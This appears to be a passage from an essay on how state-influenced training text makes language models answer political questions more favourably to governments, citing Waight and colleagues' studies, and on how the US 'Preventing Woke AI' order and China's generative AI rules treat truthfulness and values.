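The experiment by Waight and colleagues still differs from a test of rewriting. The scripted and unscripted texts were separate articles, not two versions of the same page, so they may have differed in the facts they reported as well as in their values. Nobody had told the writers to preserve a source's claims. The new text also came last in training, when it has the most influence, so a developer who spread rewrites through the whole corpus might get a weaker effect. The researchers measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true or how confident the model was in them.

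Commercial models show a pattern that fits the experiment. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which was which, and had nine research assistants pick the one more favourable to the country or leader in question. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for other questions. The same preference appeared in Claude Opus and GPT-4o when language models did the judging, and in answers to questions that real users had asked.

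Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models' responses tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could contribute to it. The researchers acknowledge that they had no commercial model trained without state media for comparison.

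If a model's answers depend on the language of the question, a calibration test in English can't show whether the model is overconfident in Chinese. The same limit would apply if a developer rewrote only the English part of a corpus.

### Rules that demand both truth and values

Some governments now ask developers for accuracy and for particular values in the same document. In the United States, the White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's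 outputs unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

The first condition would count against a rewriter that drops hedges if the trained model also dropped them. The second condition could allow a first-person reflection more easily than a judgment mixed into a factual account. Both conditions apply to a model's outputs and leave the choice of training text to the developer.

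The order is not neutral about which values count as ideology. Its example is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it calls one of the most destructive ideologies. Supporters could reply that it chose an example where distortion had actually occurred, as in Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. But a model can distort history in favour of any value, so a fair test of neutrality would have to include errors that favour the government in power.

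AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the order as enacted and notes that it applies mainly to government, not private companies. The administration issued guidance for agencies in December 2025. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) described the guidance as more like the rules for high-risk contracts than the order itself, and noted that it used the word "woke" only when citing the order's title.

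China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public there. Unlike the American order's two principles, they deal with training data directly. Article 7 requires developers to take effective measures to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. Article 4 requires providers and users of the services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system.

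These demands can conflict. An accurate account of how the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would make the training data more truthful, but the government censors such accounts. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered 99 percent of their prompts more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, in English as well as Chinese. That comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the training text, because the companies also built their models differently.
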